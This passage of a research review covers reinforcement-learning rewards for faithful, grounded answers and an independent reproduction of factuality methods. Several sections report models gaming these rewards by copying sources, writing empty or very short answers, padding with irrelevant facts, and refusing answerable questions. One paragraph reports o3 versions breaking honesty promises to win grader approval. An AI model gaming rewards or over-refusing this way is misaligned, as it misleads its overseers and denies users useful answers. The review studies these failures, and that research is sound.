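| Step | Final answer | Answer-only GRPO | Nie and colleagues | Gui and colleagues (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Right | Up | Up | Up |
| Unsupported | Right | Up | Down | No change |
| Supported | Wrong | Down | Down | No change |
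| Unsupported | Wrong | Down | Down | Down |

In the Eiffel Tower example, Nie and colleagues' method would discourage the trace with the wrong days but the right answer, while Gui and colleagues' method would only avoid reinforcing the wrong days. However, Nie and colleagues' step reward would also penalise the two correct statements in the trace with the counting error, and Gui and colleagues' method would not.

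The methods also check steps against different evidence. Nie and colleagues' checker accepts any sentence that the document supports, so the policy can earn reward with true but useless sentences. Asked which of two films had the older director, one policy wrote paragraphs restating who had directed which film. The researchers therefore deduct reward for sentences that closely repeat earlier ones. Gui and colleagues check each step against only the facts needed for the answer, so an irrelevant fact doesn't count as support. However, their method needs a list of those facts for every training question.

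### Restarting from the last supported step

Nie and colleagues' method also generates better continuations for the policy to learn from. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the system cuts the trace just before it and has the policy continue from there. The original and new traces both go into the group that GRPO compares.

Suppose the policy correctly generates a sentence saying that the tower closed on Tuesday, then wrongly adds that it should reopen on Friday. The system keeps the first sentence and samples a new ending, which gives Thursday. If the original trace has a reward of 0.2 and the new one 0.8, the shared opening effectively gets the average, 0.5. The old ending is 0.3 below that average and the new one is 0.3 above it. This difference gives the policy a training signal that locates the error in the first trace, even without a separate score for each sentence.

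If the checker finds nothing wrong with a trace, the system samples another from the beginning, so every prompt gets the same number of traces. These are the averages over five question-answering datasets:

| Model | Training | Faithful answers | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion | None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| | Answer-only GRPO | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| | Nie and colleagues' FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
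| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | None | 81.3% | 60.2 |
| | Answer-only GRPO | 80.0% | 63.7 |
| | Nie and colleagues' FaithRL | 83.5% | 65.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | None | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| | Answer-only GRPO | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| | Nie and colleagues' FaithRL | 91.5% | 73.7 |

The reasoning improved more than the answers did. In traces with correct answers to the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for the larger Qwen3 model. Qwen3-32B, which was not used in the reward, judged whether sentences were supported.

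The comparison with answer-only GRPO is less convincing. A reward for right answers should raise the answer score, but the DeepSeek model's score fell by six points. Probably something went wrong in that run, or the model's answers became wordier, which lowers F1 even when they contain the right words.

Resampling seems to matter more than the sentence scores. Without it, only 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers were faithful, barely more than before training, although its answer F1 still rose to 54.3. Part of the reason may be that HHEM-2.1, the checker that produces the sentence scores, makes mistakes. Compared with human annotations of 200 of the model's responses, it had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%.

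### A reward based on the model's starting point

Gui and colleagues also changed the reward for the final answer. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination, and they count a refusal as an error only when the question is answerable. Their test sets mix answerable questions with questions that lack a necessary document, where the right response is "I don't know".

Before training, they measure the share of questions the model gets right, x, and the share it hallucinates on, y. The reward is then:

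- y for a correct answer, or for refusing an unanswerable question
- 0 for refusing an answerable question
- −x for a wrong answer

The researchers call this a geometric reward because they plot a model's correct and wrong rates as a point on a graph. If training moves the model from (x, y) to (C, H), the average reward is yC − xH. Its size is twice the area of the triangle formed by those two points and the origin, and it is positive when the ratio of wrong to correct responses has fallen.

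For a question that the policy correctly identifies as answerable, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the policy's chance of being right is above x / (x + y). On the MuSiQue test questions, an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 54.1% of the time and wrong 32.8% of the time, which would put the threshold at 62%. Qwen2.5-7B started at 59.2% and 16.3%, so its threshold would be 78%. The threshold is therefore higher for a model that starts out more reliable, whereas TruthRL sets it at 50% for every model.

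The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-7B over three sets of questions, calculated from the published rates.

| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: correctly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 18.7% | 32.0% | 86.3% |
| Answer-only GRPO | 78.2% | 16.2% | 5.5% | 87.5% |
| TruthRL | 73.3% | 9.7% | 17.1% | 91.1% |
| Gui and colleagues' FaithRL | 70.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 94.1% |

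Overall, this FaithRL cut the rate of wrong answers from 14.4% with answer-only GRPO to 7.3%. The share of correct responses, which includes correct refusals, was almost the same. But on answerable questions, the FaithRL model got fewer right than the GRPO model and refused almost four times as many. Some users would prefer the GRPO model, especially if most of their questions have answers in the documents.

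The reasoning also became more faithful, with the share of supported steps rising from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. Answer-only GRPO and TruthRL brought no meaningful improvement. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 checked steps both for the training updates and for this measurement, so an independent judge might find a smaller gain.

The geometric reward, which doesn't check steps, accounted for most of the reduction in wrong answers. On its own, it cut the rate of wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%, but the share of correct responses also fell, from 82.8% to 79.8%. Adding the step adjustment lowered wrong answers to 7.3% and raised correct responses to 82.4%. The step checks therefore mainly helped the policy become more cautious with little loss of correct responses. They added about 14% to the computing time.

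### No credit for a right answer with a bad citation

MedAgent-R1 goes further and withholds credit for a right answer if any claim in the evidence summary fails a check. This is a gate like HARPO's, except that HARPO withholds a reward for good writing. The full reward is:

reward = A × G + 0.5F + 0.2V − 0.1N / 8

- A is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- F is the average entailment score of the claims if each one scores above 0.7 against at least one passage it cites. If any claim falls short, F is −0.5.
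- G, the gate, is 1 if F is positive and 0 otherwise.
- V is the share of searches that returned relevant text.
- N is the number of searches, up to a limit of eight.

In an invented example, a model makes three searches, all of them relevant. When every claim passes, their average score is 0.9.

| Answer | Claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | All pass | 1.61 |
| Wrong | All pass | 0.61 |
| Right | One fails | −0.09 |

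A wrong answer with sound citations therefore earns a higher reward than a right answer with one unsupported claim. The medical system's accuracy was still 75.1%, compared with 74.6% for the answer-only reward, and the fabrication rate fell from 31.8% to 4.7%. Without the gate, but with the other terms, the fabrication rate was 12.8%.

GPT-5.5, which played no part in the reward, judged the claims. Two physicians also checked 300 cited claims and put the rates at 29.9% for the answer-only model and 5.2% for the full model. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had flagged, so these figures are better evidence of a large gap between the models than of either model's actual rate.

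A claim passes if any one of its citations supports it, so the policy could search repeatedly and attach many passages to each claim to raise the chance that one fits. The limit on searches restricts this, and the last term slightly penalizes each search. Removing that term raised fabrication only to 5.8%, so piling up citations was not a serious problem in this experiment, perhaps because the limit of eight was enough.

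The gate checks less than the two FaithRL methods do. It covers the evidence summary but not the reasoning before it, so a policy could reason from an unsupported claim without penalty as long as it left the claim out of the summary.

### Paying the policy to correct itself

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, reward the policy for repairing a faulty step. Their checker labels each step in a search-based trace as sound or as having one of three faults, and each fault calls for a different response:

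| Checker's label | Reward for the step | Repair | Reward for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | +0.20 | – | – |
| Evidence is relevant but incomplete | −0.05 | Search for the missing link | +0.10 |
| Evidence is irrelevant | −0.10 | Search again with a new query | +0.10 |
| Claim contradicts the evidence | +0.05 | Retract the claim | +0.15 |

Ignoring a fault subtracts 0.15 from the reward, and an exactly right final answer adds 1. A contradiction earns a small bonus because the researchers worried that a penalty would teach the policy to hide contradictions behind vaguer claims. As a side effect, contradicting the evidence and then retracting the claim in a sound step earns 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.40, the same as two sound steps. The rewards add up over the trace, so five sound steps earn as much as an exactly right final answer.

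Over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B's exact-match accuracy rose modestly, from 32.1% to 35.4%. A single-run comparison showed a 5.6-point advantage over Search-R1, which trains a model to search by rewarding only its answers. Exact-match scores don't measure whether the reasoning behind those answers became more faithful.

The checker is also only moderately accurate, with an F1 of 72.0 on 181 human-labelled steps. Ji and colleagues show that a worse checker could easily go unnoticed. Two alternatives flagged about 95% of all steps and did no better than chance at telling sound steps from faulty ones. Yet they scored 91.4 on a test that measured only whether the checker had flagged anything in a trace with a wrong answer. Used as a reward, either would have penalised nearly every step the policy wrote.

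## How models raise the score without grounding their answers better

Training can go wrong even when the checker is accurate, because a model can earn a high faithfulness score by copying its sources, saying very little or refusing to answer. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham and colleagues examine a common reward, the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. Models trained on it learned to copy, and the usual ways of preventing this led them to exploit the reward in other ways.

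### Why copying pays

Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half its words fall in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. They call all other sentences authored, meaning the model wrote them itself.

Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share of authored sentences that it accepts. The reward is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of sentence is:

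R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a

Rearranging gives:

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

The first term measures how reliable the model's own sentences are. The second is a bonus for copying, which is positive whenever copied sentences pass more often than those the model wrote itself.

Before training, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, but only 4.2% of those it copied. So s_a is 0.847 and s_c is 0.958. At those rates, the expected reward is 0.847 + 0.2 × 0.111 = 0.869 for an answer that copies one sentence in five and 0.936 for one that copies four in five, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

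Copying does make text more faithful, so the checker isn't simply biased towards familiar wording. RAGTruth contains 131,087 sentences in which people marked the errors, and 12.2% of the authored sentences had an error, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. The error rate was 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying and 0.6% in the tenth with the most. A reward that favours copying can therefore score every sentence correctly and still fail to teach the model to write more reliably.

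### What training did to one model

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. The table shows the results on ASQA. A sentence counts as empty if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures how many of the known short answers appear in the response.

| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copied words | Refusals | Empty sentences |
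|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |
| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

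Plain GRPO, which had no KL penalty, brought the reward close to its maximum but made the answers much worse. Copying nearly doubled, answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and exact match fell by 18 points. By the end, 81% of answers contained no sentence the model had written itself.

Llama-3.1-8B learned a different exploit under the same training. It copied very little, and its most common sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward reached 99.8 and its exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

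A KL penalty with a β of 0.04, the value *DeepSeekMath* used, kept Qwen's copying at its original level. But refusals more than doubled, answers got shorter, and more of the sentences were empty. Pham and colleagues argue that no other β would remove the problem. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(R/β). With β at 0.04, the factor for an answer with a reward of 1.0 is about 150 times the factor for one with 0.8, whether the higher reward came from copying or careful writing. With β at 0.4, it is only 1.6 times as large, but the incentive for careful writing shrinks equally. Some value of β might still make the damage tolerable, but the reported runs used only 0.04 or no penalty.

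The copy penalty subtracts reward in proportion to the share of copied words. The researchers set its size so that a copied sentence would earn no more than one the model wrote itself. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model refused almost two-thirds of the questions. A refusal contains no copied words, so it avoids the penalty. The average reward was still 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of the refusals. Many of them were also wrong, since an LLM judge found that, across all the models and question sets, the passages at least partly answered 47% of the questions that models trained with this penalty refused.

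DPO did the least damage, but it also increased copying. Even when the researchers used only pairs whose two answers copied almost equally, the share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. One likely reason is that the checker also favours close paraphrase, so training a model to prefer well-supported answers pulls it towards the wording of its sources. Among authored sentences, the checker accepted 91% of the third that most resembled the passages and 75% of the third that least resembled them.

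### Authored-Sentence Credit

GRPO can't easily correct this, because it gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. Pham and colleagues calculated that, in samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences, 58.8% of the empty ones, and 75.5% of the authored sentences that were both informative and supported. They left out answers with exactly average rewards.

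Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores every sentence separately. A sentence gets no credit if it fails any of three tests:

- **Copying:** fewer than half its words may come from copied runs of five or more words.
- **Emptiness:** the checker must not accept the sentence when it receives the question in place of the passages.
- **Support:** the checker must put the probability that the passages support the sentence above 0.5.

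If a sentence passes all three, its credit depends on that probability, p:

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

The credit rises from 0 when p is 0.5 to 1 when p is 1, so a sentence that the checker barely accepts gets little credit. ASC then subtracts the average credit of all sentences across the group's answers and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with whole answers.

Suppose the passage is the two-sentence news item about the Eiffel Tower, and a user asks why the tower closed and when it will reopen. The policy writes two answers, and the checker's probabilities are invented:

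| Answer | Sentence | Result | Credit | GRPO advantage | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Eiffel Tower closed to visitors on Tuesday because of high winds. | Copied | 0 | +1.00 | −0.75 |
| 1 | The tower has closed. | Empty | 0 | +1.00 | −0.75 |
| 2 | Strong winds forced the tower to shut. | Supported, p = 0.87 | 0.80 | −1.00 | +1.75 |
| 2 | Visitors should be able to return on Thursday. | Supported, p = 0.66 | 0.40 | −1.00 | +0.50 |
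| 2 | It also closed twice last month. | Unsupported | 0 | −1.00 | −0.75 |

The passage supports both sentences in answer 1, so its ordinary reward is 1. Answer 2 gets 0.67 because the passage supports two of its three sentences. GRPO therefore reinforces the copied and empty sentences and discourages the two useful ones. With ASC, the average credit is 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so only the useful sentences get positive advantages.

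ASC also removes an incentive to write shorter answers. Leaving out the invented sentence would have raised answer 2's ordinary reward to 1. With ASC, it would have slightly lowered the advantages of the answer's two useful sentences, to +1.51 and +0.30, because the group's average credit would have been higher.

Pham and colleagues prove that a copied, empty or unsupported sentence always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit. This guarantee depends on the tests classifying the sentence correctly. It also doesn't require an answer to be complete, although all four models trained with ASC wrote longer answers on average than before.

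### How well it worked

The researchers tested the four models, which had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, on five question sets, three of which they had not used in training. Across the 20 pairings of model and question set, ASC lowered the share of authored sentences without support by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer by a median of 46%.

Gemma-4-31B judged the errors, and a smaller MiniCheck model counted the supported sentences. Neither was used in training, but the MiniCheck model belongs to the same family as Bespoke-MiniCheck, the checker used for the reward, so the two may make some of the same mistakes. AlignScore, a less closely related scorer, accepted a larger share of authored sentences after ASC training in 19 of the 20 combinations.

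The table compares ASC with three other training methods. Each cell gives the share of authored sentences that Gemma rejected, followed by the number of supported authored sentences per answer. The sentence reward, like ASC, scores and compares individual sentences, but it omits the tests for copying and emptiness and gives every supported sentence the same credit.

| Training | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
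|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7%, 2.2 | 7.0%, 2.2 | 17.9%, 1.1 | 24.9%, 0.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9%, 2.0 | 3.1%, 1.6 | 12.5%, 1.1 | 16.7%, 0.9 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 0.9%, 1.2 | 6.4%, 2.3 | 12.2%, 1.4 | 16.7%, 1.2 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1%, 2.2 | 4.5%, 2.4 | 10.7%, 1.0 | 14.7%, 0.9 |
| ASC | 2.9%, 3.0 | 5.4%, 3.0 | 10.9%, 1.6 | 16.1%, 1.6 |

ASC had the most supported authored sentences for every model, but not the lowest error rate for any. The simpler sentence reward had a lower error rate than ASC for three of the four models. Pham and colleagues exclude a result from their ranking if copying, empty sentences or refusals rise by more than 3 percentage points, or if answers become much shorter. Under this rule, ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. If the limit were 10 points, it would have the lowest in only 8. The evidence that ASC gets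 models to write more supported sentences of their own is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents errors better than other rewards.

Two graduate-level annotators also checked the results without knowing which model had written each sentence. For each of 250 questions from ELI5, a set that asks for simple explanations, they read one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the version trained with ASC. They judged 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the ASC model's, a relative reduction of 25%. Gemma's figures for the same model and question set showed a larger relative reduction of 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%. The human check confirmed the improvement but covered only one model and one set of questions.

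The annotators also compared whole answers from all four models. They preferred the ASC model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, and called the other 41 ties. Two LLM judges rated these two models' answers about equal.

The main drawback of ASC is that models trained with it rarely refuse to answer. Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. Most of the untrained models' refusals were justified because the passages didn't contain the answer. When the ASC models answered such questions anyway, an LLM judge usually preferred the refusal.

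A policy could also pass the copying test by keeping each sentence just under the limit. That didn't happen here, as the share of authored sentences just below the limit fell from 11.3% before training to 9.2% after. A close paraphrase still passes as authored, but the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained ones in 17 of the 20 combinations.

### When a reader wants the source's words

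Someone checking a contract clause or a drug dose may prefer the source's exact wording, and the RAGTruth labels suggest that copied text is safer. Long and colleagues (2026) train models to copy more so that they hallucinate less. Pham and colleagues accept that some applications need verbatim quotation but say that ordinary faithfulness rewards already produce it.

ASC isn't the best choice for a reader who only wants every sentence supported. On average across the 20 combinations, the reward's checker accepted 90.6% of sentences from the ASC models, including copied ones, compared with 92.2% with the sentence reward and 92.7% with GRPO and a KL penalty.

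But the prompt in these experiments required answers in the models' own words, so copying broke the instructions. Plain GRPO didn't produce a good quoting system either. Its 14-word answers contained far fewer of the known answers than the untrained model's did, since a copied sentence can be accurate without addressing the question. Readers may also not like heavy copying, even when it is accurate. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), cited by Pham and colleagues, studied AI search engines and found that answers with more precise citations tended to contain more copying, and that people rated such answers less useful.

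A developer who wants quotations could reward them by requiring quotation marks and checking that each quotation helps answer the question. A reward based only on the share of supported sentences does neither, and it doesn't measure whether a model can combine several sources in its own words.

### Other exploits and the cost of blocking them

Copying is one of five exploits that researchers have reported with faithfulness and factuality rewards. All five can raise the score even when the scorer makes no errors.

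| Exploit | Why the score rises | Defence | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copied text is nearly always supported | Copy penalty | Many more refusals |
| | | ASC's copying test | Close paraphrases pass |
| Brevity | Fewer claims mean fewer errors | Reward for detail | Padding with general facts |
| Empty statements | The question alone supports them | ASC's emptiness test | An extra check for each authored sentence |
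| Refusal | There is no claim to reject | Separate score for abstaining | Too many refusals or too many guesses, depending on the score |
| True but irrelevant claims | The scorer checks support, not relevance | Relevance judge | Little effect if its weight is low |

A model can raise its score by making fewer claims. An extreme case occurred when Amatya and colleagues reproduced FAITH, a method by Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) that rewards correct short answers. In their reproduction, the reward accepted any output that appeared within the correct answer, and the policy learned to reply in a word or so. When asked for a biography, it made an average of 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. Yet it had the highest share of supported claims of the five methods Amatya and colleagues compared.

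Chen and colleagues at Meta tried a reward for detail. They also matched the lengths of the answers in their DPO pairs, because the more accurate answer is usually the shorter one. Yu and colleagues countered the same tendency with HARPO's gated writing reward.

**Empty statements.** When Pham and colleagues removed the emptiness test from ASC, the share of empty sentences in Qwen3.5-9B's answers rose from 13.3% to 19.1%. The error rate on ExpertQA, a question set not used in training, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

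**Refusal.** KnowRL (Ren et al., 2026) gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than declining only when the policy's chance of being right is above two-thirds.

Amatya and colleagues found that KnowRL training collapsed into refusals whenever they used the learning rate in the released code or skipped the initial supervised stage. Ren and colleagues' released model avoided this collapse but still declined to answer most questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Its score rose from 2.0 to 5.7, largely because the metric leaves out refused questions.

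*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reviews similar results from other methods. With one method, excessive refusal faded as training continued under a milder penalty for wrong answers, but a harsher penalty led the model to refuse everything. KARL, by Gao and colleagues (2026), has the policy explore possible answers before a separate stage teaches it when to abstain. Gao and colleagues had found that a fixed reward with three values, one each for correct, wrong and declined answers, can make early refusals permanent.

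**True but irrelevant claims.** The relevance term in the Meta reward did little to discourage padding in Amatya and colleagues' shorter training run. The model's biographies still tended to earn higher rewards when they contained more irrelevant claims, because the term for supported claims outweighed the relevance term. Giving relevance more weight might help, but the reward would then depend more on an LLM judge's opinion of which answer is better.

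### Learning to please the grader

A policy might also learn to pursue its grader's approval, whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's o3 on documents describing what its grader rewarded. The rate at which a late version broke a promise to be honest was 87% if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty, compared with 40% and 24% for an earlier version. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in December on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Neither study tested a faithfulness reward.

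## Whether the reductions hold under independent measurement

Most results so far come from the researchers who designed the rewards, and each team chose its own model, questions and scorer. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues, from the company Factiverse and three universities, published the first independent reproduction study of five methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the method of Chen and colleagues at Meta, which they call FactGRPO. None of the five reproduced in full. When the researchers trained the same model with each method and ran the same tests, none of the methods beat the original model by a substantial margin. All five methods aim at factuality, not faithfulness to a supplied document.

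### Rebuilding the published methods

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave a small Llama 2 model retrieved passages, which made its biographies more accurate. They then used DPO to train the model to write such biographies without the passages. The share of correct facts fell from 39.1% to 23.5%, probably because the model had learned to make claims that its earlier training didn't support. When the DPO pairs contained only the model's own answers, written without passages, the share was 41.6%. FLAME therefore uses the model's own answers for factual questions, and adds separate DPO pairs for accuracy and helpfulness.

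Lin and colleagues reported that 47.9% of biography facts from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 were correct with FLAME, compared with 42.3% after standard training. A judge rated the two models' answers about equally helpful. Amatya and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 51.6% to 54.2%, and their judge preferred FLAME's answers only 37.7% of the time. They had to replace unreleased reward models with their own and use a newer judge, so they can't tell what caused the loss of helpfulness.

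*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) trains on individual answers and sentences labelled good or bad. Its main score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, counted up to 100. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the score rose from 61.7 to 86.5, mostly because the answers got longer. The average number of claims per answer rose from 66.8 to 135.1, while the supported share rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. These averages imply that unsupported claims also increased, from about 15 to 28 per answer.

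The released 8-billion-parameter FactAlign version of Llama 3 held up better. Amatya and colleagues counted 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones in its answers than in the original Llama 3's. The supported share rose by 5.5 points, close to the 6.6 that Huang and Chen had reported. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the Gemma model, its score fell by 2.6 points. They had left out the general preference data used in the original training, and Huang and Chen's own run without that data hadn't improved the score either.

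Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, reward supported facts in the model's reasoning as well as correct answers and refusals. They also retrained the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with TruthRL's reward, which makes their paper a small independent test of that method. These are the results on 300 SimpleQA questions:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
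| TruthRL | 1.3% | 61.0% | 37.7% |
| KnowRL | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |

KnowRL's 20.3-point reduction came entirely from refusals, since the model got five questions right both before and after training. TruthRL's reduction also came entirely from refusals, although correct answers had increased too in its original experiment, where models could read retrieved pages. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 questions, it refused 93.0% and got two right, compared with nine for the untrained model. That refusal rate is so far above the published one that the released model may not be the one in the table.

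*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether a model knows the answer to a question and includes that estimate in both the prompt and the reward. A second model then corrects the answer using Wikipedia passages. Amatya and colleagues left out the second model and measured an average gain of 0.3 points on questions the first model was expected to know. The published gain without the second model was also small, at 1.2 points, compared with about 10 for the full system. Most of FAITH's improvement therefore seems to come from retrieval rather than the reward.

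The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training. The share of claims that were supported rose by 1.1 percentage points on biographies and 2.8 points on other factual requests, but the number of supported claims fell. Because the average reward barely moved during the run, the result is weak evidence of what full training would do.

### Five methods on one model

To compare the methods on the same model, Amatya and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with each one. They used VeriScore to grade biographies and responses to Alpaca-Fact, a set of factual requests. They used GPT-4o to grade answers to SimpleQA and to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

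| Method | Claims per biography | Supported, biographies | Supported, Alpaca-Fact | Correct, SimpleQA | Correct, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% | 3.4% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 3.2% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% | 3.2% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% | 3.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% | 5.2% | 23.1% |
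| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% | 4.9% | 17.0% |

None of the improvements in the table is statistically significant. FactGRPO's apparent gain on SimpleQA came from answering more often. Its refusals fell from 81.2% to 41.4%, and its wrong answers rose from 15.4% to 53.4%.

Two improvements, both on biographies, became significant after a language model removed claims that didn't address the request. FAITH's share of supported claims was 37.2%, compared with 28.3% for the untrained model, but its answers were usually only a few words long. FactGRPO's combined score for accuracy and detail rose from 0.325 to 0.342.

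FactGRPO's gain in the combined score depends on how many supported claims an answer needs for full marks. The gain stopped being significant when the researchers raised that target from 20 to 23. But FactGRPO also had a significantly higher share of supported claims than the untrained model when they checked its biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results. The method may therefore have had a small real effect even with so little training.

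Most changes in behaviour, good or bad, appeared in the supervised stage that precedes preference training or reinforcement learning. The later stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and the supported share of long answers by less than three points. FactGRPO's extra wrong answers on SimpleQA, for instance, were already present after supervised training.

### What the rewards encouraged

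Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour format, length or brevity over factuality and relevance. KnowRL's reward, for example, lost most of its signal on long answers because the Llama model didn't write the tags that the format check expected, and the fact check looked for a Wikipedia page with the question as its title. KnowRL's answers became longer and less accurate.

The reward was probably not the main cause of FAITH's brevity, though. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 during supervised training, which used short quiz answers as examples, and it stayed at 3 after reinforcement learning.

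FactGRPO's reward gives the same credit to any supported claim, whether or not it answers the question. Asked for a biography of a humorist named Shaolin, the model said it might not know of one and then described the Shaolin Temple in China. That answer scored 0.84 out of a possible 1 on the factuality term. It came from a first run without the relevance term, but that term adds at most 0.1. In the run with the full reward, 36% of biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims.

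This is good evidence that the reward can be exploited, but it only weakly suggests that training taught the model to exploit it, because every method that produced long answers had irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of its biographies, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range.

The researchers also used all five rewards to score the answers from every method except FAITH. Only FactAlign's and FactGRPO's rewards gave the highest scores to the model trained on them, and FactGRPO's did so only because the other models' answers lacked the required format. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's own. Some of these runs apparently failed to raise even their own training reward, so they don't show what successful training would do.

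### How well VeriScore matched human judgement

Two of the researchers independently checked 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims they could compare, and VeriScore matched them on 84% of those they agreed on. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

VeriScore therefore makes models look less accurate than they are. If those rates held for the untrained model's biographies, about 57% of the claims would be supported instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because the audit excluded claims the annotators disagreed on and balanced accepted and rejected claims. A reward based on such verdicts would also penalise many supported claims.

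The relevance filter made similar mistakes. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the number of irrelevant claims is probably overstated too.

Other choices in the scoring mattered more than the training method:

- **Evidence.** Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered the supported share by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers.
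- **Empty answers.** FAITH's supported share on Alpaca-Fact was 10.1% when answers without claims counted as zero, and 78.1% when the researchers left them out.
- **Repeat runs.** VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from the same answer less than half the time.
- **Judge.** Replacing GPT-4o with an open model changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades.

### What the reproduction leaves open

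Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, so they can't tell how much results vary between runs. In the common comparison, they trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, instead of updating the whole model. They also used one fairly small model and less training than in the original papers.

Some methods were also at a disadvantage in the shared comparison. FLAME depends on a model learning from its own answers, but its supervised examples there came from people and from the older Llama 2. KnowRL and FAITH were designed for short questions with known answers, although FAITH's paper presents it as a general method.

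The short reinforcement learning run doesn't fully explain the gap between the two FactGRPO results, because they already differed after supervised training. Chen and colleagues reported that supervised training alone raised the supported share from 25.9% to 36.5% on biographies and from 60.2% to 70.1% on Alpaca-Fact. Amatya and colleagues trained on the same 3,000 released examples and saw almost no change on either. The adapters or differences in scoring might account for this. Amatya and colleagues also list the missing detail term as a departure from the paper, but it doesn't explain the difference, because the paper's main model omitted it too.

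### A second comparison

In May 2026, Luo and colleagues published their own runs of the Meta reward and Binary RAR, as baselines for a new method. The clearest comparison with the original papers is on biographies. The table gives the share of claims that were supported, as measured with VeriScore.

| Reward and model | Measured by | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta reward, Llama 3.1 8B | Chen and colleagues | 25.9% | 47.1% |
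| | Amatya and colleagues, short run | 35.8% | 36.9% |
| | Luo and colleagues | 41.4% | 44.2% |
| Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B | Chen, Asai and colleagues | 23.8% | 54.2% |
| | Luo and colleagues | 30.7% | 29.6% |

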